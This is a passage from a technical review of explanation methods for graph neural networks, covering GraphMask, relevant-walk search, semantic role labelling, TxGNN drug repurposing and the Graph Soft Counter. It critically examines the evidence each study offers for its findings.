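The likely explanation is that the random-removal experiment replaced blocked messages with GraphMask's learned baseline, while the layer test dropped messages without a replacement. This is an inference from the numbers. If it is correct, part of the loss in the layer test comes from giving the later layers vectors unlike any they received in training. Dropping the first layer would affect two later layers, dropping the second would affect one, and dropping the third would affect only the final scoring. That alone could produce the order in the table, even if all three layers carried equally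 useful information.

GraphMask's ranking of the layers also depends on counting every edge equally. The first layer has 51.6% of the retained edges, but complement edges account for 31.9 points of that. Without them, it would have 19.7 points, about the same as the third layer's 19.6 and less than the second's 28.8. Many complement edges may carry less information than a few match edges, so the number of retained edges in a layer is a poor measure of how much the layer matters.

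Better evidence against GNNExplainer's ranking comes from its masks. Schlichtkrull and colleagues inspected them and found that GNNExplainer could usually reproduce the prediction by keeping only top-layer edges that pointed to the predicted answer. This is the same hindsight bias seen on the star graphs. When they ran GraphMask without amortisation on this network, it kept only 6% of the edges, 91% of them in the top layer. Integrated gradients instead underestimates long paths, which makes its scores hard to compare between layers.

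De Cao and colleagues provide some independent evidence that the later layers matter less. In their preliminary trials with one to seven layers, accuracy was essentially the same for every network with at least three. They also found that Entity-GCN's own gates kept more of the old vectors at each successive layer. But such gates can be misleading, and the trials don't establish how much the first three layers matter relative to each other. A fairer test would replace one layer's messages at a time with a baseline trained for that purpose.

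### Scoring whole paths

Even if GraphMask identifies the right edges at each layer, joining them doesn't necessarily give the paths that information took. Suppose mention C receives messages from A and B in one layer and sends messages to D and E in the next. D responds only to the information from A, and E only to the information from B. All four messages are necessary, so GraphMask should retain all four edges. These edges form four paths, but A → C → E and B → C → D carry no information that affects the result. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' path statistics may include many such paths.

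An alternative is to score whole walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for the input and one for each layer, in which each node passes information to the next. It can stay at the same node by using a self-loop. In the two-layer "Sequa" network, five walks contribute to the final value of 15:

| Walk | Contribution |
|---|---|
| engines → makes → Sequa | 8 |
| makes → makes → Sequa | 2 |
| makes → Sequa → Sequa | 2 |
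| Sequa → makes → Sequa | 2 |
| Sequa → Sequa → Sequa | 1 |

A method called GNN-LRP calculates these scores by working backwards from the output. In the second layer, 12 of the 15 points come from "makes". In the first, 8 of the 12 points at "makes" come from "engines". The walk through both therefore gets 15 × 12/15 × 8/12 = 8. In general, with one number per node:

$$R(v_0, \ldots, v_L) = r(v_L)\prod_{k=1}^{L} T_k(v_{k-1} \to v_k)$$

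Here $r(v_L)$ is the relevance at the last node, and $T_k$ is the share of relevance that passes back along one step. In a real network, each node is represented by many numbers, so each $T_k$ is a matrix.

The difficulty is the number of walks. With three layers, a complete graph of 59 mentions with self-loops has $59^4$ walks, or about 12 million. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, avoid scoring them all. Their search moves backwards through the layers and keeps only the best next step from each node. This works because a walk's score is a product. If all the factors are nonnegative, the best continuation from a node is the same for every walk that reaches it. For a fixed number of values per node, the time to find the top walk grows with $LM^2$ instead of $M^{L+1}$, where $M$ is the number of nodes and $L$ the number of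 layers.

That argument is exact for walks through individual neurons, after replacing negative factors with their absolute values. A walk through whole nodes adds up many neuron-level walks, so the best next step can depend on how the walk reached the current node. Xiong and colleagues use an approximation that averages over neurons when choosing each step. It found most of the top walks on small graphs where they could check every walk, but its accuracy has no theoretical guarantee.

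They tested the method on simulated epidemics among 1,000 people, using a four-layer network to predict who would be infected. The five highest-scoring walks included the true chain of infection with a recall of 94.22%. Finding the top 25 walks took 1.2 seconds, while scoring every walk would have taken more than $10^{11}$ seconds. As with the planted motifs, the network may have used evidence other than the true chain. But its accuracy was 82.5%, close to the 83.1% possible with full knowledge of the simulation, so it had probably learned much of the infection process.

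Xiong and colleagues left GraphMask out of their comparison because it was several orders of magnitude slower, so their results don't show which method finds better paths. Their method also needs a suitable rule for passing relevance back through each part of the network. For Entity-GCN, that includes the gates that mix old and new vectors.

Walk scores are harder to check by intervention than edge masks. In the "Sequa" network, blocking the message from "makes" to "Sequa" in the second layer removes three walks. Blocking the message from "engines" to "makes" in the first layer removes only one, because no other walk to "Sequa" uses that message. In a graph as dense as Entity-GCN's, almost every message belongs to many walks, so blocking messages usually can't isolate a single walk.

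## Syntactic links in a semantic role labelling model

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also applied GraphMask to Marcheggiani and Titov's network for semantic role labelling. They analysed two versions, one of which reads the sentence word by word before using the syntactic links. Both versions use the same kind of tree for the same task, so comparing them shows how much the retained edges depend on the rest of the network.

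### One sentence and its roles

Semantic role labelling starts from a predicate, a word that names an action or event, and finds its arguments, the words for who or what takes part. For the predicate "repair" in "Sequa wants to repair engines", "Sequa" has the role A0, the one who does the repairing, and "engines" has the role A1, the thing repaired. The other words get the label NULL, meaning no role. "Wants" is also a predicate with its own arguments, so the network labels the sentence again for it.

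The dependency tree of this sentence has four links:

| Head | Dependent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| wants | Sequa | subject |
| wants | to | infinitive complement |
| to | repair | infinitive verb |
| repair | engines | object |

"Engines" is one link from "repair", and the object relation almost determines its role. "Sequa" is three links away because it is the grammatical subject of "wants". Roles therefore follow syntax closely but not perfectly. *Semantic Role Labeling as Syntactic Dependency Parsing* (2020) reports that three common syntactic patterns cover most role annotations in English and Chinese.

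### Two versions of the network

The stronger version begins with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the sentence in both directions and carries information from word to word. One graph layer then passes messages along the syntactic links. A classifier uses the resulting vectors of the candidate word and the predicate to choose a role.

The graph-only version has no LSTM, so its two graph layers start from vectors for individual words, which contain no information about word order. Two layers carry information across two links, but the classifier uses the vectors at both ends of a path. In the example, the vector for "Sequa" can receive information about "to", and the vector for "repair" can receive information about "wants", so together they cover the three links between the two words. Marcheggiani and Titov's best graph-only network had three layers, but two worked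 better in Schlichtkrull and colleagues' reimplementation.

Marcheggiani and Titov expected the LSTM and the graph layer to complement each other. LSTMs do worst on arguments far from their predicate, and in the English data 20% of arguments are more than five words away. If information could cross one syntactic link directly, only 9% would still be that far. In "The company that Sequa bought last year repairs engines", for example, "company" comes six words before "repairs" but is its subject, so one link connects them.

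Their F1 scores for the assigned roles, on English development data, fit this idea:

| Network | F1 |
|---|---|
| LSTM, no graph layer | 82.7 |
| LSTM and one graph layer | 83.3 |
| LSTM and two graph layers | 82.7 |
| Two graph layers, no LSTM | 78.7 |
| Three graph layers, no LSTM | 79.5 |

One graph layer on top of the LSTM adds 0.6 points, but a second removes the gain. Without the LSTM, extra layers help substantially.

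### Keeping 4% and 16% of the messages

GraphMask retained 4% of the messages in the LSTM version and 16% in the graph-only version. Schlichtkrull and colleagues then removed some of the retained messages at random, as they had for the question-answering network:

| Messages kept | F1, LSTM version | F1, graph-only version |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| All retained messages | 86.6 | 83.1 |
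| 75% of retained messages | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| 50% of retained messages | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| 25% of retained messages | 68.9 | 58.9 |
| None | 63.8 | 56.5 |

A 25-word sentence has 24 links and therefore 48 messages per layer, excluding self-loops. At these rates, the LSTM version would keep about two messages for each predicate and the graph-only version about 15. A person can read two messages, but not the thousands that survived in a typical question-answering graph.

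The selection was also more stable. Over five random seeds, Fleiss' kappa was 0.79 for the LSTM version and 0.74 for the graph-only version. At these retention rates, this means a second run would keep about four in five of the messages the first run kept.

Removing 96% of the messages lowers the LSTM version's score by half a point, and removing half of the remaining 4% lowers it by another 12 points. In the graph-only version, removing a quarter of the retained messages lowers the score by almost nine points. So both versions need most of the messages they retain.

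With no messages retained (the bottom row), the LSTM version scores 23 points below the original, but in Marcheggiani and Titov's results, an LSTM trained without a graph layer scored only 0.6 points below the combined network. The two sets of scores are not on quite the same scale, but that can't account for a gap of this size. As with the question-answering network, a model can make up for missing edges if it is retrained without them, but not if they are removed after training.

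The drop in role accuracy may be even larger than 23 points. Marcheggiani and Titov's test scores also include credit for predicate senses (which meaning of "repair" the sentence uses), which a separate system supplies. If Schlichtkrull and colleagues scored their networks in the same way, as the level of their scores suggests, part of the remaining 63.8 comes from that system rather than from the graph layer or the LSTM.

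### The network's own gates as explanations

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested whether the network's own gates could replace GraphMask by discarding every message whose gate was more than one standard deviation below the mean. This removed 42% of the messages and lowered F1 by 16.1 points. GraphMask removed more than twice as many messages, and its drop in F1 was a small fraction of that size.

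The exact cut-off is unclear. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give a mean gate of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.7, but numbers between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 0.37. The cut-off, one standard deviation below the mean, would also be negative, so no gate could fall below it. A standard deviation of 0.07 would give a cut-off of 0.09, so the printed figure is probably missing a zero.

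The comparison also puts the gates at some disadvantage, because this test appears to have dropped messages without replacing them with a baseline, which alone may account for some of the 16.1 points. Dropping a random 42% instead would show whether low gates help at all in choosing which messages to drop.

Even so, these gates are unlikely to work as importance scores. The network computes each gate from the vector of only one of the two linked words, plus the link's direction and label, so the gate cannot reflect whether that particular pair of words matters for the current predicate.

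Training also doesn't penalise open gates, so a useless message can keep a large gate value if later weights remove its effect. A message with a small gate value may still be useful. The mean value is 0.16, so most messages are scaled down to a fraction of their size, and the classifier has learned to use them at that scale. When Marcheggiani and Titov removed the gates and retrained the model, F1 fell by only 0.3 points in English and 0.6 in Chinese, so the gates improved accuracy modestly.

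An analyst can run the same check on attention weights with little compute. Before calling low-weight edges unimportant, they can remove those edges from the trained network and see whether the predictions stay the same.

### Which relations survive

Among the retained edges, subject and object links play the largest part for verb predicates, while links to noun modifiers dominate for noun predicates, such as "repair" in "the engine repair". Schlichtkrull and colleagues find this unsurprising because these links often join the predicate directly to its arguments.

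Several relations that occur in more than 10% of examples were entirely superfluous. They include links to punctuation and hyphens, links inside names, links between coordinated words, and links to suffixes and to titles that follow a name. (The accompanying plot leaves out relations that were superfluous in more than 99% of cases, so "entirely" may allow for rare exceptions.)

The benchmark gives a role to one word rather than to a whole phrase, which explains much of this list. In "disputed those estimates", for example, "estimates" gets the role A1 and "those" gets NULL. Links inside names and most links to punctuation lie within an argument or outside all arguments, so they matter little in deciding which word gets the role. A task that required the full extent of each argument might need these links.

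In the LSTM version, 88% of the retained edges point directly at words to which the network assigns a role. This is far above chance. In a 25-word sentence with three arguments, a randomly chosen edge would point at one of them roughly one time in eight.

The figure is more informative because the network has only one graph layer. A message can therefore affect only the label of the word that receives it, unless that word is the predicate, in which case it can affect every label. GraphMask kept few messages to non-arguments, which could have helped the network reject those words as arguments, and few to the predicate, which could have helped it label every word, so the graph layer contributes mostly to the arguments' own vectors.

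Almost all of the remaining 12% point at words that are arguments of other predicates in the same sentence. The network may need a syntactic cue to identify words that look like arguments but belong to a different predicate. Alternatively, GraphMask's classifier may fail to distinguish the predicates and keep messages that are useless here. This second explanation is less likely than it sounds, because the LSTM's input marks the predicate in question and its output can carry that mark to the other words. Blocking only this 12% would show which explanation is correct.

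The vector of a retained message also combines content from the sending word with a constant for the relation label. When GraphMask keeps the message from "wants" to "Sequa", the prediction may depend on the head being "wants", or only on "Sequa" being a subject. GraphMask can't distinguish these cases because it blocks both parts of the message together.

Marcheggiani and Titov had already used a simpler kind of pruning on their Chinese network. They removed all links of one type at test time, without retraining, and measured the change in accuracy. Complement links mattered most. In Chinese, a relative clause is typically attached to a particle through such a link, often at a long distance from the word it describes. Temporal links also mattered, although they make up only about 2% of all links. Unlike a count of retained edges, this test measures how much a relation contributes to accuracy.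 But because it removes one type at a time, it can miss relations whose loss is compensated for by others.

### Paths between predicates and arguments

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also followed the path through the tree from each predicate to each predicted argument, and counted the retained edges on it. The table gives the share of paths with at least one:

| Predicate | Links on the path | Graph-only version | LSTM version |
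|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| Verb | 2 | 93% | 90% |
| Verb | 3 or more | 26% | 21% |
| Noun | 1 | 98% | 99% |
| Noun | 2 | 70% | 11% |
| Noun | 3 or more | 44% | 27% |

Both versions keep practically every direct link. They differ mainly on two-link paths from nouns, where the graph-only version keeps an edge six times as often. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the LSTM captures the information on these paths, so the graph layer has nothing to add. In "Sequa made repairs", for example, the path from the noun "repairs" to "Sequa" runs through "made". The graph-only version can connect the two words only along this path, but an LSTM can easily carry information between them because the three words stand side by side.

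But closeness can't be the whole explanation. In "Sequa will repair engines", the benchmark's trees make "will" the head of both "Sequa" and "repair", so the path from the verb to its subject also has two links and spans neighbouring words. Yet the LSTM version keeps an edge on 90% of two-link paths from verbs. Perhaps the subject label is a stronger cue to the role when the predicate is a verb, but the experiments don't test this.

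Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe longer paths as very often useful in both versions, except for nouns in the LSTM version. That holds for paths of two links, but most paths of three or more links have no retained edge in either version. In the LSTM version, the share of paths of three or more links with no retained edge is slightly higher for nouns than for verbs.

The network may also use only part of a path that contains a retained edge. On the three-link path from "repair" to "Sequa", the LSTM version might keep only the message from "wants" to "Sequa", which identifies "Sequa" as a subject, and the LSTM can connect "wants" to "repair", two words later. Schlichtkrull and colleagues see this pattern in one of their examples, where the retained edge joins an argument to a word near the predicate. The graph-only version has to use more of the path, and it keeps both edges on 45% of two-link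 paths from nouns and 19% of those from verbs.

### Does syntax help most at long distance?

Marcheggiani and Titov found that adding the graph layer improved F1 mainly for arguments far from their predicate, because the LSTM already handled nearby ones accurately. GraphMask's results are only partly consistent with this finding.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues plotted how often the network retained the end of the path, the part that leads into the argument, at different distances from the predicate. As the distance grew, the graph-only version retained it more often, while the LSTM version retained it less often, but only for nouns. They presumably measured distance in words, because the shares in the table above fall as the number of links rises.

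The decline for nouns does not necessarily contradict Marcheggiani and Titov's claim, because the two findings measure different things. Marcheggiani and Titov compared the accuracy of two separately trained networks, while GraphMask counts the edges that one trained network uses. The combined network keeps nearly all direct links, including short ones, even though an LSTM trained alone would label most of those arguments correctly, so it uses syntax even where syntax adds little accuracy. Conversely, a few retained edges to distant arguments could account for most of the accuracy gain, if the LSTM alone gets those arguments wrong. One could test the claim on the trained network itself by blocking the graph messages to nearby and to distant arguments separately and measuring F1 for each group.

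The results do support the more specific idea of a jump across one link. The network almost always keeps direct links, seldom uses long paths, and performs no better with a second graph layer once it has an LSTM.

### Superfluous for this network

When GraphMask finds a message superfluous, that finding holds only given everything else the network computes. For example, the graph-only version relies heavily on two-link paths from nouns, but someone who analysed only the LSTM version might conclude that these paths carry little information about a noun's arguments.

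A relation can also affect the prediction without any message in the graph layer. Marcheggiani and Titov note that LSTMs learn some syntax from word sequences alone. If the LSTM already encodes that "Sequa" is a subject, the network may use this even when GraphMask classes the subject link as superfluous, because GraphMask only masks messages between words in the graph.

The syntactic trees come from an automatic parser, and a network may learn not to use a relation that the parser often gets wrong. *Syntax-Enhanced Self-Attention-Based Semantic Role Labeling* (2019) found that the quality of the syntactic information is essential to any benefit from it. On text from outside the training domain, where parsers make more mistakes, Marcheggiani and Titov's network scored 77.2, against 77.3 for an earlier model without syntax. A network trained on better trees might use relations that this one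 does not.

The 4% of messages that GraphMask retained doesn't show how much syntax improves semantic role labelling, which researchers measure by training networks with and without it. *Syntax Role for Neural Semantic Role Labeling* (Li, 2020) describes how strong results from syntax-free networks, especially when combined with large pre-trained language models, had cast doubt on the need for syntax. But *Syntax-aware Neural Semantic Role Labeling* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that adding syntax to a strong model that used ELMo vectors raised F1 by 0.8 points, and by 1.0 point with an ensemble of models. *How to best use Syntax in Semantic Role Labelling* (2019) also reports an improvement over an ELMo-based model.

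## Knowledge graphs in drug repurposing and commonsense question answering

A knowledge graph stores facts as typed links between concepts, such as a drug acting on a protein or a gene being associated with a disease. It can have millions of links, while a sentence's syntactic tree has a few dozen. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) applies GraphMask to a medical knowledge graph with 123,527 nodes and about 8 million edges. Its network, TxGNN, looks for new uses for existing drugs. It ranks 7,957 drugs as possible treatments for 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. A second module, the Explainer, shows doctors chains of facts that connect a suggested drug to the disease.

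### How TxGNN scores a drug

In each layer, a node averages the messages from its neighbours separately for each relation type, then adds these averages to its old vector:

$$x_k(v) = x_{k-1}(v) + \sum_{r} \frac{1}{|N_r(v)|}\sum_{u \in N_r(v)} W_{k,r}\, x_{k-1}(u)$$

Here $N_r(v)$ is the set of neighbours that relation $r$ links to $v$, and $W_{k,r}$ is the relation's weight matrix at layer $k$. After the last layer, TxGNN multiplies the disease's vector, the drug's vector and a vector of trained weights entry by entry. It then sums the products and applies a sigmoid to get the predicted probability that the drug treats the disease.

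The model computes one vector for the drug and one for the disease, each from that node's own surroundings, and combines them only in the final score, so no information has to travel from the drug to the disease. With $L$ layers, the two vectors can together cover a path of up to $2L$ links.

TxGNN also blends the disease's vector with those of similar diseases, because many rare diseases have few links. The share from other diseases is $0.7e^{-0.7n} + 0.2$, where $n$ is a count of the disease's neighbours. This gives 90% for a disease with no neighbours, 55% for one neighbour and about 22% for five. The notation suggests that $n$ counts only links of the relation being predicted. If so, a disease with no approved drug takes 90% of its vector from other diseases.

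TxGNN measures the similarity of two diseases by the number of genes, symptoms, exposures and related diseases they share. This similarity is not an edge in the knowledge graph, so the Explainer has no gate for it. The chain of facts shown to the user can therefore leave out the similarity step, even when that step contributed most of the disease's vector.

### One mask for the whole graph

The Explainer keeps GraphMask's basic design, with a gate for each edge at each layer, a learned baseline that replaces blocked messages, and a multiplier that balances pruning against changes in the output. Huang and colleagues changed several details. To set a gate, they join the messages computed from the edge's two ends and pass them through a single-layer network specific to the relation type. A sigmoid turns the result into an importance score, and the gate opens if the score exceeds 0.5. The scores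 start near 0.95, so almost all gates are open at first. Each relation type also has its own baseline at each layer.

The printed formula uses this hard threshold, whereas GraphMask samples from a hard concrete distribution. Training with the threshold must therefore rely on an approximation that the formula omits.

A more important difference is that TxGNN's gates don't depend on the user's question. They depend only on the node vectors, which TxGNN computes without knowing which drug and disease the user will ask about. As the methods section defines it, the Explainer learns one mask for the whole graph. In the question-answering network that Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied, every mention's starting vector included the query, so the same kind of edge could have an open gate for one question and a closed gate for another.

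This is the extreme form of amortisation, and it protects against hindsight bias. But an edge with a high score matters for some of the training predictions, and may not matter for the drug and disease the user is viewing.

### A path from a rare kidney disorder to amyl nitrite

To explain a prediction, the Explainer combines the edge scores with the part of the graph around the drug and the disease, and extracts chains of links that connect the two. The article describes this step only in outline. Users can raise the score threshold to see fewer chains or lower it to see more.

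One of the published examples concerns nephrogenic syndrome of inappropriate antidiuresis (NSIAD), a rare disorder in which a mutation makes the kidneys reabsorb too much water. TxGNN gave the drug amyl nitrite a score of 0.995 and ranked it fifth. The Explainer connected them through four links:

| From | To | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| NSIAD | AVPR2 | gene associated with disease |
| AVPR2 | congestive heart failure | gene associated with disease |
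| congestive heart failure | NPR1 | gene associated with disease |
| NPR1 | amyl nitrite | drug acts on protein |

The medical argument is that NPR1 promotes the excretion of water, so a drug that increases its activity might compensate for the faulty AVPR2 receptors. Huang and colleagues found this argument consistent with the medical literature.

In a two-layer network of this design, the vector for NSIAD could draw on AVPR2 directly and on heart failure through AVPR2, while the vector for amyl nitrite could draw on NPR1 directly and on heart failure through NPR1. Both vectors would then contain information about heart failure, but the scoring step only multiplies them, regardless of whether that information came from the same node. The explanation would omit any edge that strongly affects the drug's vector but lies on no chain to the disease.

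The chains also don't show whether a drug helps or harms. For Kleefstra's syndrome, which involves delayed speech and underactive brain pathways, TxGNN ranked zolpidem, a sedative, first. The chain ran through a receptor that zolpidem acts on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sedation at first seems a problem for these patients, but cite reports that zolpidem can temporarily stimulate people with brain injuries or developmental disorders. The link to the receptor is compatible with either effect. The experts who interpreted the chain supplied the argument that the drug would help, and their ability to do so is evidence that the explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

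### Do the predictions survive the pruning?

Huang and colleagues did test the mask on the model. They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect ranking:

| Edges used | Share of edges | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.890 |
| Importance score above 0.5 | 14.9% | 0.886 |
| Importance score below 0.5 | 85.1% | 0.628 |

The retained edges preserve almost all of the performance, while the much larger set of discarded edges does far worse. This rules out the possibility that any large part of the graph would work as well. How poor the discarded edges' score of 0.628 is depends on the test set, because a random ranking scores the share of tested pairs that are true, which would be 0.5 if half of them were.

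However, 14.9% of the graph is about 1.2 million edges, while the explanation for amyl nitrite has four. The test supports the mask as a whole but doesn't show whether those four edges affected that prediction. Blocking them and checking whether the score of 0.995 changes would test this directly. If the score stays the same, the chain is at most one of several sufficient routes, and may be irrelevant.

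Huang and colleagues also added and removed the highest-scoring edges in stages, and report that these edges strongly affected performance. When they randomly changed the graph, the Explainer's scores changed less than those of GNNExplainer, integrated gradients and an information-bottleneck method, as one would expect from a mask fitted to the whole graph. Stability is useful, but a score based only on an edge's relation type would also be very stable.

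These tests contradict two entries in a review by Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026), *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*. One table lists the stability of TxGNN's explanations as unreported, and another lists no biomedical evaluation of GraphMask, the method TxGNN's Explainer is based on.

### What experts gained from the explanations

Twelve people took part in a pilot study: five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Each judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They saw the Explainer's chains for some predictions, and only the prediction and its confidence score for the others. Huang and colleagues randomised the order and balanced the two conditions across participants and tasks.

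| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 54.2% | 79.2% | 0.044 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.004 |
| Time per prediction | 18 seconds | 58 seconds | 0.001 |

Eleven of the twelve participants also agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable, and eight disagreed with relying on predictions without explanations.

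The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret. Twelve of the 16 predictions were correct, so someone who agreed with all of them would have been right 75% of the time. Participants did worse than that without explanations and only slightly better with them. The explanations may have helped participants tell good predictions from bad ones, or may only have made them more willing to agree. Separate results for the correct and incorrect predictions would distinguish these possibilities. Huang and colleagues report that explanations increased confidence in correct predictions, but greater confidence in incorrect ones too would suggest that participants had become more willing to agree.

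The statistical evidence for the accuracy gain is also weak. Huang and colleagues didn't adjust for testing several outcomes. A standard correction for the three outcomes in the table would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The accuracy gain would then no longer be significant, though the results for confidence and time still would be.

Even a large and certain gain would be evidence that the chains are useful, not that they are faithful to the model. The chains consist of recorded medical facts, and a fact about NPR1 can help a doctor judge amyl nitrite whether or not TxGNN used it. A program that looked up the shortest chain between a drug and a disease, without running TxGNN, might have helped just as much. The study couldn't detect this because its comparison condition had no chains. To test this, a better control would have been to show some participants chains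 made from edges that the mask had discarded.

Allemailem and colleagues accept that the study supports the explanations' usefulness, but point out that it does not experimentally confirm the proposed mechanisms.

### Does GraphMask assume a fixed depth?

Allemailem and colleagues also criticise GraphMask for assuming that the same network depth is relevant for every example. They argue that this assumption suits drug graphs poorly, because some drugs connect to a disease through one protein and others through a long chain. They don't test this claim, and it doesn't follow from how GraphMask works.

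The network under study fixes the number of layers, but GraphMask sets a separate gate for each edge at each layer, so it can retain paths of different lengths in the same network. In the two-layer "Sequa" network, keeping only the second-layer message from "makes" to "Sequa" gives a path of one edge, and adding the first-layer message from "engines" to "makes" gives a path of two. In the question-answering network, GraphMask retained paths of one, two and three edges. TxGNN adds each layer's messages to the node's previous vector, so information received at an early layer stays available without further messages.

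For an $L$-layer network, GraphMask can retain a chain of at most $2L$ links between a drug and a disease, because message passing can't cover a longer one. Leaving out longer chains is still faithful, since the network can't use them either.

A narrower version of the criticism applies to TxGNN's Explainer. Since its gates are the same for every drug and disease, it can't keep an edge at one layer for a nearby drug and at another layer for a distant one. Different pairs can still have paths of different lengths, because different edges surround them. Because training averages over many pairs, it may also close a gate that matters only for a few diseases with unusually long paths. Users see only one score per edge, so they can't tell at which layer the edge mattered. These limits come from sharing gates across pairs and showing only one score per edge, not from having a gate at each layer.

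### Pruning weights in commonsense networks

The chains in TxGNN's explanations are informative only if the network depends on particular facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN IS A COUNTER?*, found reasons to doubt that networks answering commonsense questions do so. They studied three such networks, KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN. Each takes a multiple-choice question, retrieves the part of a commonsense knowledge graph that concerns the question and one of the answers, and scores that answer. A language model also scores the text.

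Wang and colleagues pruned the networks' weights, not the edges of the graph. Their method, sparse variational dropout, replaces each weight with a normal distribution and trains its mean and variance. The loss combines the usual prediction error with a penalty that encourages noise. Training keeps the noise low in weights that matter for the predictions. The noise in other weights grows until they carry no useful signal, and the method removes them. The share of weights that survive in each part of the network then measures how much the network depends on that part.

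The pruned networks were at least as accurate as the originals on the test set of CommonsenseQA, a benchmark with five answer choices per question. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.5% for KagNet, from 71.1% to 72.7% for MHGRN, and from 73.4% to 73.6% for QA-GNN.

In all three, almost none of the weights that process the initial node vectors survived. These vectors represent what each concept means, so the networks could work without information about whether a node stood for "milk" or "lava". QA-GNN could also work without a score for each concept's relevance to the question. Few weights survived in the layers that compute its attention, while more survived in the layers that compute the content of its messages. But the edge encoder, which receives the relation type and the types of the two nodes, such as "question concept" or "answer concept", resisted pruning.

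This result is about what this kind of network needs in order to do well on these questions. It doesn't show which weights the original networks relied on, because the pruning happened during training. A network can learn to do without an input that another network uses heavily, as with the word vectors that Li and colleagues deleted.

### An edge counter in place of the network

Wang and colleagues then built a much simpler model, the Graph Soft Counter. A small network assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1, based only on its relation type and the types of its two nodes. Two layers without weights then add these numbers. In the first layer, each node sums the numbers on its incoming edges. In the second, each edge adds the sum at its source node to its own number, and each node sums its incoming edges again. The final score is the sum at a central node that represents the whole question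 and answer.

Suppose the question is where to keep milk cold, and one of the answers is "fridge". The central node connects to "milk", "cold" and "fridge", and "fridge" also connects to "milk" and "cold". Each link to the central node has a value of 0.1 in both directions, and each link between a question concept and the answer has a value of 0.9. After the first layer, "milk" and "cold" each have 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, and "fridge" has 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.9. The central node then gets 3 × 0.1 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.9 = 4.2. For the answer "shelf", which connects to "milk" but not "cold", the same calculation gives 2.4.

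The 4.2 is just the sum of all the edge values, counting both directions. This holds whenever the central node connects to every other node, as it does in the best version of the model, which uses only concepts from the question and the answer. The score is then a weighted count:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t n_t\, s_t$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of edges of type $t$, and $s_t$ is the value the model gives that type. In the example, each edge between a question concept and the answer adds 1.8, whichever concepts it joins.

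Wang and colleagues also tried an even more direct version, in which they counted the edge types and gave the counts to a small neural network. The table shows test accuracy with the language model RoBERTa. OpenBookQA is a benchmark of elementary science questions.

| Graph model | Trainable parameters | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RoBERTa alone) | – | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| KagNet | 700,000 | 69.0% | – |
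| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| Direct edge counts | – | 74.1% | – |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.5% | 70.3% |

The counter beat QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA by 1.1 points, slightly more than the spread of QA-GNN's own runs (±0.9), but by only 0.1 points on the benchmark's official test set (76.2% against 76.1%). It did at least as well as QA-GNN with about a thousandth of the parameters. The counter did best on graphs without intermediate concepts, which contained no chains through concepts outside the question and answer. When intermediate concepts were added, in graphs of up to 256 nodes, accuracy was between 72.8% and 74.4%.

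These results show that counting is enough to match the larger networks on these benchmarks, but they don't prove that the larger networks count. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence of similar behaviour. The counter's correct answers overlapped most with QA-GNN's, less with MHGRN's, and least with those of RoBERTa alone. However, the models' accuracy follows the same order, and more accurate models tend to share more correct answers anyway. In their abstract, they cautiously conclude that existing networks "may only" perform simple reasoning such as counting.

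One could test a trained QA-GNN by swapping concepts' vectors, or by reconnecting the links while keeping the number of each type the same. If its answers rarely changed, it would be using the counts. Frequent changes would mean that it depends on particular facts, even though a model that only counts can match its accuracy.

### When a path is the wrong explanation

If a model counts edges, presenting a path as its explanation is misleading even when every edge on the path contributes to the score. For example, the Graph Soft Counter would give the same score if a link joined "lava" to "fridge" instead of "milk" to "fridge", as long as the edge type stayed the same, so the path doesn't show that the score depends on milk. A better explanation would be that this answer has two links to the question and the other has one. Edge pruning may not reveal the problem, because a blocked edge still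 delivers its baseline and can still be counted.

This doesn't necessarily apply to TxGNN, which averages the messages within each relation type, whereas the Graph Soft Counter adds them. Averaging removes the effect of the number of neighbours on the sum. TxGNN could still use counts in other ways. The number of neighbours determines how much information TxGNN takes from similar diseases when it represents a disease, and training could store information about how many connections a node has in its starting vector.

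Allemailem and colleagues describe the corresponding risk in medical graphs. Researchers have recorded more links for well-studied drugs and genes, so a model can do well by favouring nodes with many links. A faithful explanation of such a model would highlight these nodes and might look like a biological mechanism. The risk isn't universal, since some heavily connected proteins, such as p53, are central to disease. Allemailem and colleagues recommend comparing the model with a baseline that sees only the number of links, and rewiring the graph at random while keeping each node's number of links fixed. If the predictions stay the same after the rewiring, they can't depend on the particular facts in the displayed chain. According to Allemailem and colleagues, Huang and colleagues tested TxGNN on diseases without known drugs but not for this kind of bias.

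## What it means to remove an edge and what fidelity scores measure

Most of the evidence so far comes from removing edges and checking whether the output changes. But "removing an edge" can refer to different computations. Yao and Zhao reran their network on a smaller graph, while GraphMask keeps the graph and replaces some messages. An edge can matter under one procedure and not the other.

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) defines two kinds of removal. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph, such as node degrees and attention weights. Message suppression sets the message on the edge to zero but leaves the graph, the degrees and the attention weights unchanged.

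Suppose a node takes the mean of three messages, 6, 3 and 3, and an analyst removes both 3s:

| Treatment of the two 3s | Computation | Result |
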